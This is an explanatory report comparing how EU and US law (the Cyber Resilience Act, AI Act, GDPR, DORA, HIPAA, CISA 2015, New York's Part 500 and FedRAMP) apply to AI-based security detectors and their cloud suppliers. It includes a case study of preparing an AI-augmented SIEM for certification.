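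Two other requirements matter particularly for detectors. The product may process only the data necessary for its purpose, so the maker has to consider data minimisation before any customer uses the tool. The product must also minimise its negative effects on the availability of other devices and networks, so the maker of a detector that can isolate machines should consider the effects of isolating the wrong one.

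The Cyber Resilience Act is mainly about whether attackers can compromise the product. It sets no minimum detection rate, so a detector could comply and still miss many attacks. The CE mark shows that a product meets EU requirements, but the payments firm cannot treat it as evidence of accuracy.

### When a cloud service counts as part of a product

The Cyber Resilience Act generally does not cover a cloud service that customers use on its own, which falls under NIS2 instead. But the Act does cover a product's remote data processing if the maker designed the software for that processing, or had someone design it, and the product could not perform one of its functions without the processing.

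The vendor's detector probably meets this test. The program that the vendor installs on the firm's laptops collects telemetry, but it cannot detect unusual behaviour without the analysis in the cloud. The program is a product, so the vendor must secure both it and the cloud software it relies on. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover the US cloud company's general infrastructure because the vendor is not responsible for its design.

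If the firm instead sent its logs to the vendor using functions already built into its own systems, there might be no product, so the vendor could run the same analysis without a CE mark. The distinction is partly justified, because software on 3,000 laptops gives attackers another way in and NIS2 still applies to the service. But the risk from the cloud part is much the same in both cases. The Commission's non-binding guidance from July 2026 addresses remote data processing, and vendors with mixed products should check it before deciding that they are exempt.

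### Where SIEM and intrusion detection fall

Most makers can assess their own products, but the Cyber Resilience Act has stricter procedures for "important" products, which it divides into two classes. SIEM systems are in class I, and intrusion detection systems are in class II. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) defines the categories:

| Type of tool | What it mainly does | Class | Who assesses it |
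|---|---|---|---|
| SIEM | Collects and correlates data from several sources and presents the results for security purposes | I | The maker if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Anti-malware | Finds, removes or quarantines malicious software | I | The same |
| Intrusion detection | Monitors traffic inside a network and identifies intrusions | II | An outside body |
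| Intrusion prevention | Detects intrusions and actively responds to them | II | An outside body |
| Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) | Coordinates and automates responses to attacks | Generally not a SIEM, so neither class unless another category fits | Usually the maker |

For either class, a suitable EU security certificate can replace these procedures. Makers of free and open-source products in either class can assess the products themselves if they publish the technical documentation.

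The class depends on a product's core functionality, so an extra feature does not necessarily change it. The payments firm's detector is hard to classify because it correlates records from laptops, email and payment systems, like a SIEM, but also detects intrusions and suspends accounts. The European Commission expressly includes host-based systems, which run on individual machines, among intrusion detection and prevention systems. This weakens the argument the vendor could make that its tool reads records and does not monitor network traffic. If the vendor sells the tool mainly to stop intruders, class II seems more likely.

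Under these definitions, a maker of response software that can isolate a thousand machines may be allowed to assess its own product, while a SIEM that only displays alerts may need an outside assessment. The vendor's new investigation agent could also qualify for self-assessment if the vendor sold it separately as response software. An attacker who controlled such an agent could do great damage, so the lighter treatment is hard to defend on security grounds.

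### The link to the AI Act

If the maker of a high-risk detector relies on the Cyber Resilience Act to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, its declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. That includes protection against attackers who manipulate training data, which the Cyber Resilience Act's list of requirements does not mention. The maker would still have to test how often the detector makes mistakes, because accuracy and robustness remain separate duties.

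An outside body must normally assess an insider-threat tool against the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements if the tool is a class II product under that law, even where the AI Act lets the vendor assess it alone. The vendor can use one set of technical documentation and one declaration for both laws.

### A case study of an AI-augmented SIEM

*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos et al., 2026) describes how a small team prepared one product, SEUXDR, for these rules. SEUXDR is made by Clone Systems, a security company in Cyprus. It combines Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, with a language model that reads alerts and chooses responses. If the model is unavailable, or the action is outside its permitted playbooks, SEUXDR uses fixed rules instead. Programs on customers' computers carry out the response, using only commands from an approved list.

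Six engineers began the work in October 2025, using a compliance platform called CYBERFORT. They followed six steps:

1. They defined the product and its legal class. They included the central software, the AI component and the programs on customers' computers, but not the customers' operating systems or other infrastructure.
2. They registered each component separately, so that each could have its own evidence and support period.
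3. They ran five scanning tools to list software components, find known vulnerabilities and test the code, web interface and network. They added existing evidence such as earlier penetration tests.
4. They linked each risk to the controls that reduce it, the company policy behind those controls and the relevant legal objective.
5. They listed the gaps, with a person responsible and a deadline for each.
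6. They generated reports for management and a draft declaration of conformity.

The team identified 30 risks and rated 12 critical, 14 high and 4 medium. To reduce them, it mapped 65 controls (safeguards such as mandatory multifactor authentication), 55 from the platform's standard list and ten from a separate catalogue for AI. The team addressed 27 of the 42 objectives that the platform uses for the Cyber Resilience Act, or 64%. An objective counts as addressed when the team has linked controls to it, which does not prove that the product meets the objective.

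The AI component needed 14 controls for only four risks, or 3.5 per risk, compared with about 2.2 for the product as a whole. For the risk of unsafe automatic actions, the team collected logs of the model's decisions, records of human approvals, a test of the emergency off switch and a plan for reversing mistakes. Koutidis and colleagues argue that general controls on access and software changes would not have covered the AI risks.

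Most of the gaps were in documentation. Usually a control already worked, but nobody had approved the policy behind it or filed the evidence. The team also practiced reporting an invented vulnerability and finished well within 24 hours. In doing so, they found that only one person had an account for ENISA's reporting platform, and that the company had no template for informing customers and no written procedure for legal approval. They fixed all three problems that week.

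These findings are plausible and useful to other small vendors, but the evidence is limited. The study covers one product from one company, and three of its five authors work there. Clone Systems also publishes the compliance platform's code. No outside assessor checked the results, and the authors do not report how many gaps were in documentation and how many were technical. A process built around policies and evidence may find missing paperwork more easily than bad decisions by the AI. The study does not measure how often the language model chose the wrong response, although Tsegai and colleagues' tests of agents show how serious such errors can be.

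### Could the maker assess SEUXDR itself?

Koutidis and colleagues classify SEUXDR as a class I product and conclude that Clone Systems can assess it without an outside body, a procedure called internal control. Article 32 allows this for class I products only if the maker fully applies harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable certification scheme. Harmonised standards are official European standards, and they count here only once the EU has listed them in its Official Journal. If none of these standards, specifications or schemes exist, the maker needs an outside assessment.

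The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are not ready. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has drafted one for SIEM systems (*prEN 304 622 V1.0.0*) and another for firewalls and intrusion detection (*Cybersecurity requirements for firewalls, intrusion detection and/or prevention systems*, 2026). *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, reports that the Official Journal had not listed any standard for the Act by 11 November 2026. The public comment periods had closed, but the drafts still had to pass a formal vote.

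The study's conclusion is therefore premature. Clone Systems could use internal control after December 2027 if the EU lists the SIEM standard in time and the company applies it in full. The study does not mention this condition or claim that the company has met it through certification, but it does say that the declaration of conformity is awaiting legal review of this point.

SEUXDR's classification is also uncertain. The tool includes host-based intrusion detection and responds to attacks, so an authority might consider it an intrusion prevention system. That would put it in class II, which requires an outside assessment even if the company applies a harmonised standard. The open-source exception might help, since the product has public code repositories, but only if the whole product qualifies as open source and the company publishes the full technical documentation.

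Other vendors of AI-based SIEM systems face the same uncertainty. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the draft SIEM standard has only about two dozen requirements and leaves much of the protection to the environment where the customer runs the product. A vendor can start working towards the standard now, but should also contact an outside assessor well before December 2027 in case the standard is late or the product turns out to be in class II.

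## How does United States law treat the same tool?

US law generally gives companies more freedom than EU law to monitor their own systems. The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so a company's duties depend on its sector, its customers and the states where it operates. A hospital, a New York payments company and a supplier to the federal government could buy the same detector and face three different sets of requirements, few of which mention AI.

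### Permission to monitor

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept the contents of electronic communications without a court order, unless an exception applies. People whose messages a company illegally intercepts can sue, and a court may award each of them $10,000 or more. A related law restricts recording addressing information, such as which server a laptop contacted. The Wiretap Act mainly affects detectors that read email or web traffic in transit, since counting the files someone opened does not intercept a communication.

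The Department of Justice's *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2018) describes two exceptions that allow a company to intercept messages. A company that provides an electronic communication service, such as staff email, may intercept messages to protect its rights or property. It may also intercept them with a user's consent, which it can obtain through a login banner that staff must click. In the EU, that click would count for little as consent. US federal law requires only one party's consent, but California and some other states require everyone's, so an employee's click may not cover a customer who writes to her.

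A third exception, for computer trespassers, lets investigators acting under government authority intercept an intruder's communications with the system owner's permission. It does not cover a detector used only on the owner's behalf. The U.S. Code's *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications* also excludes from its definition of a trespasser anyone the owner knows to have a contract for access to the system. When the alert arrives, nobody knows whether the finance employee or an intruder with her password is using the account. The intruder would be a trespasser, but the employee probably would not be, even if she were stealing the files.

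### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The 2015 Act gives companies clearer permission to monitor systems. *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* in the U.S. Code allows a private company to monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrides the Wiretap Act. A vendor may monitor a customer's systems with the customer's authorisation and written consent. The U.S. Code (2020) defines monitoring to include acquiring, scanning and possessing information, so the permission covers stored telemetry as well as live traffic.

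The permission is limited to security. According to the Department of Justice, it does not cover investigations of employee misconduct unrelated to a cyber threat. A US company could therefore examine the 400 files under the Act, but it would need another legal basis to read messages for signs that an employee was looking for a new job. The login banner might be enough, and that requirement is much easier to meet than the GDPR's test for reusing data.

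*Protection from liability*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over monitoring that complies with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Automated responses have weaker protection. The Act lets a company operate "defensive measures" on its own systems, and suspending an account probably counts as one, but the liability section covers only monitoring and the sharing or receipt of information. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists "implementing protective actions" among the protected activities, which is broader than the text of that section. If an employee sued over a wrongful lockout, her employer could argue that the Act authorised it, but could not count on the liability section to have the case dismissed. The Act also does not override contracts, so a company that has agreed not to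 read its staff's private messages remains bound by that promise.

Before a company shares a threat indicator, such as the address an attack came from, it must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. It can review each indicator or use software to do this. If an intruder took over the finance employee's account, the company could give other payment companies the intruder's IP address, but it should normally remove the employee's name and any customer names in the file titles.

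This duty is far narrower than data minimisation under the GDPR. It applies only when a company shares an indicator, so it does not limit what the detector collects. It probably does not apply to telemetry the company streams to its vendor, because the vendor is monitoring the company's systems with the company's consent.

### Is the 2015 Act still in force?

The Act was in force on 9 December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extended it again. Its original term ended on 30 September 2025. On 12 November 2025, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*). On 3 February, President Trump signed a retroactive renewal that lasted until the end of September (Mondaq's *Congress reauthorizes CISA 2015 through September but then what*). A stopgap funding law then moved the expiry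 date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

According to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026), the House's next stopgap bill includes another extension of that law. The House passed the bill 344 to 74 on 9 December, while the Senate was still working on its own package (*The House passes a short-term government funding bill*, Freking, 2026).

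Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long-term renewal of the Act because he wants it to ban government pressure to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan to lead the committee. She co-sponsored a bill to extend the Act through fiscal 2035, so a long-term renewal looks more likely next year.

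A lapse would not make it illegal to share threat information, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Cybersecurity sunset*. But companies would lose their immunity for new monitoring, though they would keep it for anything they did before the expiry date (Mondaq's copy of *Cybersecurity sunset*). They would again have to fit their monitoring into the Wiretap Act's exceptions and follow state laws that the 2015 Act had overridden. An employer with login banners and signed policies would notice little difference. The risk would be greatest for tools that read outsiders' messages in states that require everyone's consent.

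The Congressional Research Service warns that the market for providing cybersecurity services to other companies "may collapse" without the Act. That seems exaggerated, since companies sold such services before 2015 and during the Act's six-week lapse in 2025. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new participants.

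### Hospitals and HIPAA

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects identifiable health information held by most health-care providers, health insurers and their contractors. Its Security Rule requires audit controls, which record and examine activity in systems containing electronic patient data. Hospitals must also review this activity regularly. The rule does not specify how often or with what tool, so a detector can do much of the review, provided someone follows up its alerts.

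Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital group, paid $5.5 million in 2017 to settle a case involving poor review of such records. Someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open patient records every day for a year, affecting 80,000 people. Behaviour analytics might have caught this, but closing the account when the employee left would have prevented it.

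The Security Rule also protects the availability of patient data. Hospitals must have a procedure for obtaining necessary data in an emergency, so a detector that can lock out a doctor needs a fast override.

A security vendor becomes a business associate, roughly HIPAA's version of a processor, when it creates, receives, maintains or transmits patient data on a hospital's behalf. A vendor that sells detection software but never has access to the data is not a business associate. If the vendor runs the detector in its own cloud and the logs identify patients, it is a business associate and must itself follow the Security Rule. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also treats a cloud host as a business associate when it stores only encrypted patient data and has no key. A narrow exception covers companies that only carry data, such as internet providers.

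### The stalled Security Rule amendments

In January 2025, HHS proposed the largest revision of the Security Rule in more than a decade. The current rule labels many of its detailed measures "required" or "addressable". A hospital can skip an addressable measure, such as encrypting stored data, if it documents why the measure is not reasonable and adopts an equivalent where it can. The proposal would remove this distinction and require an inventory of technology assets, as Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule update delayed until 2027* describes. It would also require real-time monitoring for unauthorised activity. HHS said the inventory would have to include AI software that handles patient data.

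None of this is law yet. HHS has moved the planned date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and changed its status from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026). Clark Hill suggests that the administration may be reviewing the policy or planning to narrow the proposal. HHS finalised changes to HIPAA's separate Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, but they mainly concern patients' access to their records and care coordination (Hellman, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, 2026).

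The EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health record software, objects that parts of the proposal are too vague. For example, passwords would have to follow "current authoritative source recommendations", but the proposal does not name the source (EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026)). The objection is reasonable because a hospital could follow one expert body and later learn that its regulator preferred another. Naming a specific standard would solve this, but the rule could then become outdated.

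A hospital that buys a detector today has to meet only the existing rule. Asking the vendor for an inventory and real-time alerts would still be sensible, since both are useful whether or not the proposal is adopted.

### A hospital sends its logs to a language model

Suppose a nurse's account opens 80 patient records in an hour, when she normally opens 15. She may be stealing data or covering for a sick colleague. The hospital's detector sends the log to a language model run by another company to check whether the activity looks like theft. The log contains her user name, the patients' record numbers, their wards and the exact times.

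The log is patient data because it shows that identifiable people received care. The detector's vendor is therefore a business associate of the hospital, and the model company is too, as the vendor's subcontractor. If the model company rents servers from a cloud provider that stores or processes the logs, that provider is also a business associate. HIPAA requires a contract at each step:

| Document | Who prepares it | What it should cover here |
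|---|---|---|
| First business associate agreement | Hospital and detector vendor | Permitted uses, safeguards, incident reports, subcontractors, and return or deletion of the data |
| Second agreement | Detector vendor and model company | The same restrictions, and whether the model company may keep the logs or train on them |
| Third agreement | Model company and cloud provider | The same restrictions for the stored or processed data |
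| Risk analysis | Each of the four organisations, for its own systems | Leaks, wrong verdicts, lockouts of clinical staff, and text planted in a log to mislead the model |
| Decision on the minimum necessary data | Hospital, with the vendor's help | Why the model needs each field |
| Evaluation after changes | Each organisation affected | Whether a new model or new data flow changes the risks |
| Activity records | Each organisation, for its own systems | What the detector sent, what the model returned, who reviewed it and what they did |

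The hospital does not need its own contract with the model company if the vendor arranges the service. If the hospital connects the detector to a model through its own account, it needs a business associate agreement with the model company. It must also keep its required HIPAA documentation for six years.

Sending the logs without these agreements would be an unauthorised disclosure. HIPAA presumes that such a disclosure is a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the data was compromised. A hospital that has to notify patients must do so within 60 days of discovering the breach.

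The hospital could also avoid sending identifiable patient data. HIPAA no longer applies to data once an expert finds a very small risk of identification, or once the hospital removes 18 listed types of identifier and has no actual knowledge that the rest could identify a patient. The hospital could replace each record number with a random code, remove ward names and express times as minutes since the first event. The model could still detect that the account opened 80 different records in an hour, but not that the nurse had opened her neighbour's record, which is a common form of snooping. The hospital could check for that with an ordinary rule on its own computers.

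HIPAA protects the patients in this log, but not the nurse. It does not cover her employer's records about her as an employee, and it gives her no right to contest a lockout. In the EU, the GDPR would protect both her and the patients, and the hospital would need both a legal basis and an exception for special categories of data.

### New York's rules for financial companies

The New York Department of Financial Services supervises banks, insurers and many payment companies that operate in the state. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, requires them to monitor authorised users and detect unauthorised access to confidential information. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule imposes similar duties on many financial companies that are not banks.

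Part 500 requires larger companies to use endpoint detection and response software, which watches individual machines for anomalous activity, and a system that centralises logs and security alerts. Neither tool has to use AI, and the company's head of information security can approve an equally secure alternative in writing. A company counts as larger if it had at least $20 million in annual revenue from New York business in each of the last two years and has either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in total annual revenue. A US version of the payments firm, with 3,000 staff, would need both tools if it met the New York revenue threshold.

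By 15 April each year, the company's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security must certify that the company materially complied with Part 500 in the previous year, or acknowledge that it did not. They need records to support the certification, so they have a strong personal interest in knowing whether the detector works. The company must also report certain incidents to the department within 72 hours.

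The department's October 2024 guidance on AI covers attacks that use AI, such as deepfake phone calls, and the risks of a company's own AI tools, which may collect large amounts of confidential data and depend on outside suppliers. The department advises companies to include these tools in their risk assessments and inventories, check their suppliers, and watch for unusual queries that could extract confidential data. It also recognises that AI can help review logs and detect anomalies.

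The guidance explains how Part 500 applies to AI but adds no new requirements. It sets no maximum rate of false positives and does not address when a tool may lock someone out. Part 500 requires a new risk assessment when a change in technology materially alters the company's cyber risk. Switching on the vendor's investigation agent would probably require one.

### Selling to the federal government

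A vendor that wants to sell a cloud-based detector to federal agencies usually needs authorisation through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). On the traditional route, the vendor documents its security controls, an independent assessor tests them, and an agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can then reuse the assessment. The standard list contains 323 controls for services whose compromise would cause serious but not severe harm.

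FedRAMP has been redesigning this process since March 2025 through a programme called FedRAMP 20x. The programme aims to replace much of the written documentation with repeated automated checks, for example that the vendor encrypts data and restricts access. This suits frequently updated detectors better than an annual assessment. However, passing these checks, like carrying the CE mark, does not show that a detector is accurate.

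Under notification rules that FedRAMP introduced in 2025, the vendor's duties depend on the type of change:

| Type of change | Example for a detector | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Installing ordinary security patches | No special notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Notify agencies within ten business days after finishing |
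| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that sends federal data to another company or trains on it | Give notice at least 30 business days before starting, with final plans at least ten business days before |

The vendor's new investigation agent would probably be a transformative change if it sent telemetry to an outside model company. That company's service would also need to be part of the security assessment or have its own authorisation.

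These categories work well for tracking where federal data go, but less well for changes in the detector's behaviour. Suppose the vendor replaces one model with another on the same servers, and the new model locks out twice as many harmless users. The change could still count as adaptive, so an agency might hear about it only afterwards. Agencies that allow automated responses should therefore use their contracts to require advance notice and test results.

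### Comparison with the European Union

US law is more permissive on monitoring and automated lockouts, while some of its sector rules are stricter:

| Question | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What does a company need before it monitors staff? | A legal basis, and a need for each type of data | Usually a security purpose or consent; some states also require notice |
| Can a locked-out person contest the decision? | Yes, if it is solely automated and significant | No general federal right; California's rules cover some decisions |
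| Do the rules name a type of detection tool? | DORA requires automatic alerts but leaves the choice of tool open | New York names two for large financial companies, but allows equivalents |
| Must executives certify compliance every year? | Not under DORA or NIS2 | Yes, under Part 500 |
| Must an outsider test a cloud service before customers use it? | Not generally | Usually, if the customers are federal agencies |

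The difference is largest for employees. A US employer can often monitor all 3,000 staff after giving them a notice and a banner to click, without showing that a less intrusive method would fail. It may have to negotiate with a union, but most US workers do not have one.

Vendors of most detectors have few AI-specific duties in either the EU or the United States. The AI Act places most detectors outside its high-risk category, and in the United States neither the 2015 Act nor the current Security Rule mentions AI. Daniel told Roll Call that the 2015 Act's definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about attacks on AI, but that the law should explicitly include threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by collecting its answers.

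No US rule described here sets a minimum accuracy for detectors, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against vendors that mislead customers about accuracy. In 2024, it accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI-based scanners distinguished weapons from harmless objects, and the settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. A vendor that advertised the 99.9% accuracy from the earlier login example could face a similar complaint, even though the figure is correct. Vendors can largely avoid this risk by not publishing accuracy figures.

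## Who is responsible when the tool runs in another company's cloud?

The payments firm remains responsible for the monitoring and for its own security, even when the detector runs in another company's cloud, so it has to answer for several suppliers that it can only partly inspect. Those suppliers also have their own duties, and a vendor that trains a shared model on its customers' telemetry may become a data controller as well.

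### Four companies and one login record

Suppose the firm switches on the vendor's investigation agent, which sends parts of each alert to a language model run by a US company. Four companies now handle the finance employee's login record, including two sub-processors, which are processors hired by another processor.

| Company | Role when detecting attacks for the firm | Contract it needs |
|---|---|---|
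| Payments firm | Controller | With the vendor |
| Detector vendor | Processor | With the firm and with each sub-processor |
| US cloud company | Sub-processor | With the vendor |
| Model company | Sub-processor | With the vendor, including a ban on training with the firm's data |

Deutsche Telekom's *Supplementary Terms and Conditions for Data Processing*, for example, make the customer of a managed detection service the controller and Telekom the processor. A third company can also be involved, as when BT sells a detection service built on software from CrowdStrike, a US security company.

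Article 28 of the GDPR requires a written contract that describes the processing, its duration, the types of data and the people concerned. Under the contract, the processor must:

- use the data only on the controller's documented instructions, including for transfers abroad
- bind its staff to confidentiality and secure the data
- hire sub-processors only with the controller's authorisation, and impose the same data protection duties on them
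- help the controller answer people's requests, report breaches and prepare impact assessments
- delete or return the data when the service ends
- provide the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits

The instructions should cover automated responses, such as which accounts the detector may suspend and for how long. CrowdStrike's *Global Data Protection Agreement* (2024) counts commands that a customer sends through software interfaces as documented instructions. An administrator who changes a setting may therefore be giving the processor a legal instruction, so the firm should control who can change settings.

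Customers have little power over the choice of sub-processors. CrowdStrike gives at least 30 days' notice of a new one, and a customer may object. CrowdStrike then decides whether to look for an alternative. If it declines, or cannot offer one within 90 days, the customer may cancel the affected service but cannot block the sub-processor. Cancelling is a poor option for a firm that needs a working detector every night.

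A provider can also add a new model to an existing tool through an update. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that in June 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added its GuardDuty detector to the services that may include generative AI from its Bedrock platform. Customers who had already approved GuardDuty would have had to notice the change to know to reassess the tool.

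Under the EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024), controllers must always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor, and a description of what each one does (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend*). They do not have to read every contract further down the chain. They decide case by case which ones they need to read, according to Mondaq's *Notable developments in the interpretation of key GDPR concepts*. The payments firm should probably read the model company's terms, since a language model could receive file names and messages.

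If a sub-processor leaks the data, the vendor is fully liable to the firm. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, the finance employee can claim all her damages from any controller or processor that bears some responsibility for the leak, and that company can then recover the other companies' shares from them.

### Why vendors pool telemetry

Suppose a new type of attack hits one company in 500 each month. The payments firm would see it about once every 42 years, too rarely to be useful for training. A vendor with 2,000 customers would see about four cases a month and could use the first to protect its other customers.

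Pooling can also reduce false positives. An unfamiliar program on one laptop looks suspicious to the firm, but the vendor may know that it runs harmlessly on 50,000 machines elsewhere.

These benefits are greatest for malicious files, addresses and sequences of commands, which look similar at every company. They are much smaller for personal routines, because the finance employee's travel habits reveal almost nothing about staff at another firm. A vendor therefore has a good case for pooling file fingerprints but a weak one for pooling named employees' login histories.

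### When pooling makes the vendor a controller

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. A vendor can argue that it trains the model on customers' behalf because shared protection is part of what they buy. This is plausible when the vendor blocks a malicious address for everyone after one customer reports it, but less plausible when the vendor chooses what to train, keeps the model after the customer leaves and sells it to others. In the second case, the vendor is probably a controller for the training.

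The published terms of two large vendors show how unclear responsibility can be. CrowdStrike describes its platform as "a crowd-sourced environment, for the benefit of all customers". It uses data from the platform to respond to threats against any customer and to "improve the functionality of, and develop" its products, without identifying one customer to another. These terms are undated and still cite a transfer agreement that the CJEU annulled in 2020, so a buyer should check its own contract.

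CrowdStrike's data protection agreement requires the company to follow the customer's instructions "as set out in the Agreement". The Agreement includes terms that let CrowdStrike develop its own products, so a customer who signs it is arguably instructing CrowdStrike to do so. A regulator would be unlikely to treat that wording as decisive, because the roles of controller and processor depend on who actually makes the decisions.

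SentinelOne, another US vendor, says it acts "exclusively" as a processor and uses personal information only for "providing and enhancing" its products and services on the customer's behalf. But it also claims ownership of "System Data", which includes anonymised data, threat detections and "system behavioral information". It describes only some of this data as anonymous. CrowdStrike's equivalent categories are narrower because they exclude personal data.

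AWS's *Opting out of using your data for service improvement* explains that GuardDuty customers who manage their accounts centrally can stop AWS from using their data to develop its security services. An opt-out is better than no choice, but a customer that never found the setting has hardly instructed AWS to use its data this way.

As a controller, the vendor could still pool data legally by relying on its own legitimate interest, if that interest passed the balancing test. It would also have to inform people and deal with their objections. The payments firm would need a legal basis for handing over the data, and CrowdStrike's terms require the customer to promise that it has one.

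Replacing names with codes may help, because under the *EDPS v SRB* ruling coded data may not be personal for a recipient that cannot identify anyone from it. The finished model still needs its own check. The EDPB said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, since it may be possible to extract some of that data from the model.

The payments firm should ask the vendor to pool only threat data that contains no personal details and to train any behavioural model separately on the firm's own data. If the vendor refuses, the contract should at least state that the vendor is a controller for training, so that someone is clearly responsible for it.

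### DORA's rules for contracts and exits

Under DORA, a financial firm remains fully responsible for its compliance when it outsources technology. The firm must maintain a register of its technology contracts. Before signing one, it must assess the risks, including overdependence on one supplier.

Every contract must describe the service, state where the supplier will process and store data, and guarantee that the firm can recover its data if the supplier fails. It must also cover help during incidents, cooperation with supervisors and termination. Stricter rules apply if the service supports a critical or important function, which a detector guarding payment systems probably does. The contract must then include:

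- precise performance targets
- tested contingency plans
- participation in threat-led penetration tests
- rights of access, inspection and audit for the firm and its supervisor
- a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running

Standard terms can conflict with these rules. SentinelOne forbids customers to "probe, scan or test the efficacy or vulnerability" of its products, except for tests it coordinates with prospective buyers. It also bans disclosing performance information to any third party, which on a literal reading includes a financial supervisor. CrowdStrike prohibits stress testing and publishing performance data but lets customers compare products internally. DORA requires the payments firm to test its detection, so the firm needs a contract amendment that overrides such clauses.

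The firm also needs a tested exit plan. A new detector has no history of the staff's habits, so the firm should run both tools until the new one has learned what is normal. The firm may also be unable to export some data. The EU Data Act gives cloud customers rights to switch supplier. CrowdStrike's annex on the Act excludes "CrowdStrike Data" from what customers can export, and its general terms define this as data its products generate, including detections. The payments firm should therefore copy alerts into its own SIEM as they arrive.

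The plan must also cover the US cloud company. The payments firm has no contract with that company and cannot move the detector to another host itself, so it has to ask the vendor how long a move would take.

### EU oversight of critical providers

One firm has little influence over a global cloud company, so DORA also lets EU authorities oversee the most important providers directly. On 18 November 2025, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and markets, designated 19 of these providers (Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025)). AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft are among them (National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*). The authorities started with the registers that financial firms keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*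 (2025). The criteria include how badly a failure would disrupt the financial system and how easily firms could switch providers.

The authority overseeing a provider can demand information, inspect its premises and recommend changes. If the provider does not cooperate with information requests or inspections, the authority can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The authority cannot directly force the provider to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can require financial firms to stop using the service.

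Supervisors may learn a lot from this oversight about the computers the detector runs on, but very little about the detector itself. The 2025 list includes Microsoft, which sells security tools, but neither CrowdStrike nor SentinelOne. The payments firm keeps all its duties even when a provider is designated.

### What the firm can inspect

An unrestricted audit of a shared cloud service could expose other customers' data. DORA therefore allows the parties to agree on other forms of assurance when an audit would affect other customers' rights. Several firms can share an auditor, or a firm can use certificates and the supplier's audit reports. A firm may not rely solely on those documents over time for critical functions.

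CrowdStrike accepts audits to the extent the law requires them, provided the auditor is not a competitor, but may withhold information about other customers or anything it must keep confidential. Even with good audit rights, some facts remain hard to check:

| Subject | What the firm can check | What it must largely take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The storage region in its settings | Whether staff abroad open the data |
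| Separation | Audit reports and summaries of penetration tests | That no flaw exposes its data to another customer |
| Training | The contract and any opt-out setting | Whether its telemetry entered a training set |
| Deletion | A written confirmation | Whether copies remain in backups |
| Detection | The results of simulated attacks | How the vendor's next model will behave |

The firm does not have to trust the vendor as much if it sends less data. For example, if full file names never leave its systems, the firm does not have to rely on the vendor to delete them properly.

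### Transfers to the United States

Personal data stored in an EU data centre can still be transferred outside the EU. Under the GDPR, a transfer occurs if an engineer at a vendor's US affiliate opens the telemetry remotely. CrowdStrike offers storage in the EU but says it "may Process Customer Personal Data internationally" wherever the data are stored.

The GDPR allows transfers of personal data to a country whose protection the European Commission has found adequate. Otherwise, companies usually rely on standard contractual clauses, which the Commission drafts and the importer signs. The CJEU has annulled two adequacy decisions for the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because of surveillance and the lack of redress for Europeans (WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025)). Both cases began with complaints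 by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. The 2020 judgment, Schrems II, upheld the standard clauses but requires exporters to check whether the destination's laws undermine them. If they do, exporters must add safeguards or stop the transfer.

The current decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023 and covers US companies that certify they follow its principles. It was still in force in November 2026, with more than 3,700 participants (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, has challenged it in court, arguing that the US body that hears complaints about surveillance is not independent and that the safeguards on bulk data collection are too weak. The EU's General Court rejected the case on 3 September 2025, and his appeal to the CJEU is pending.

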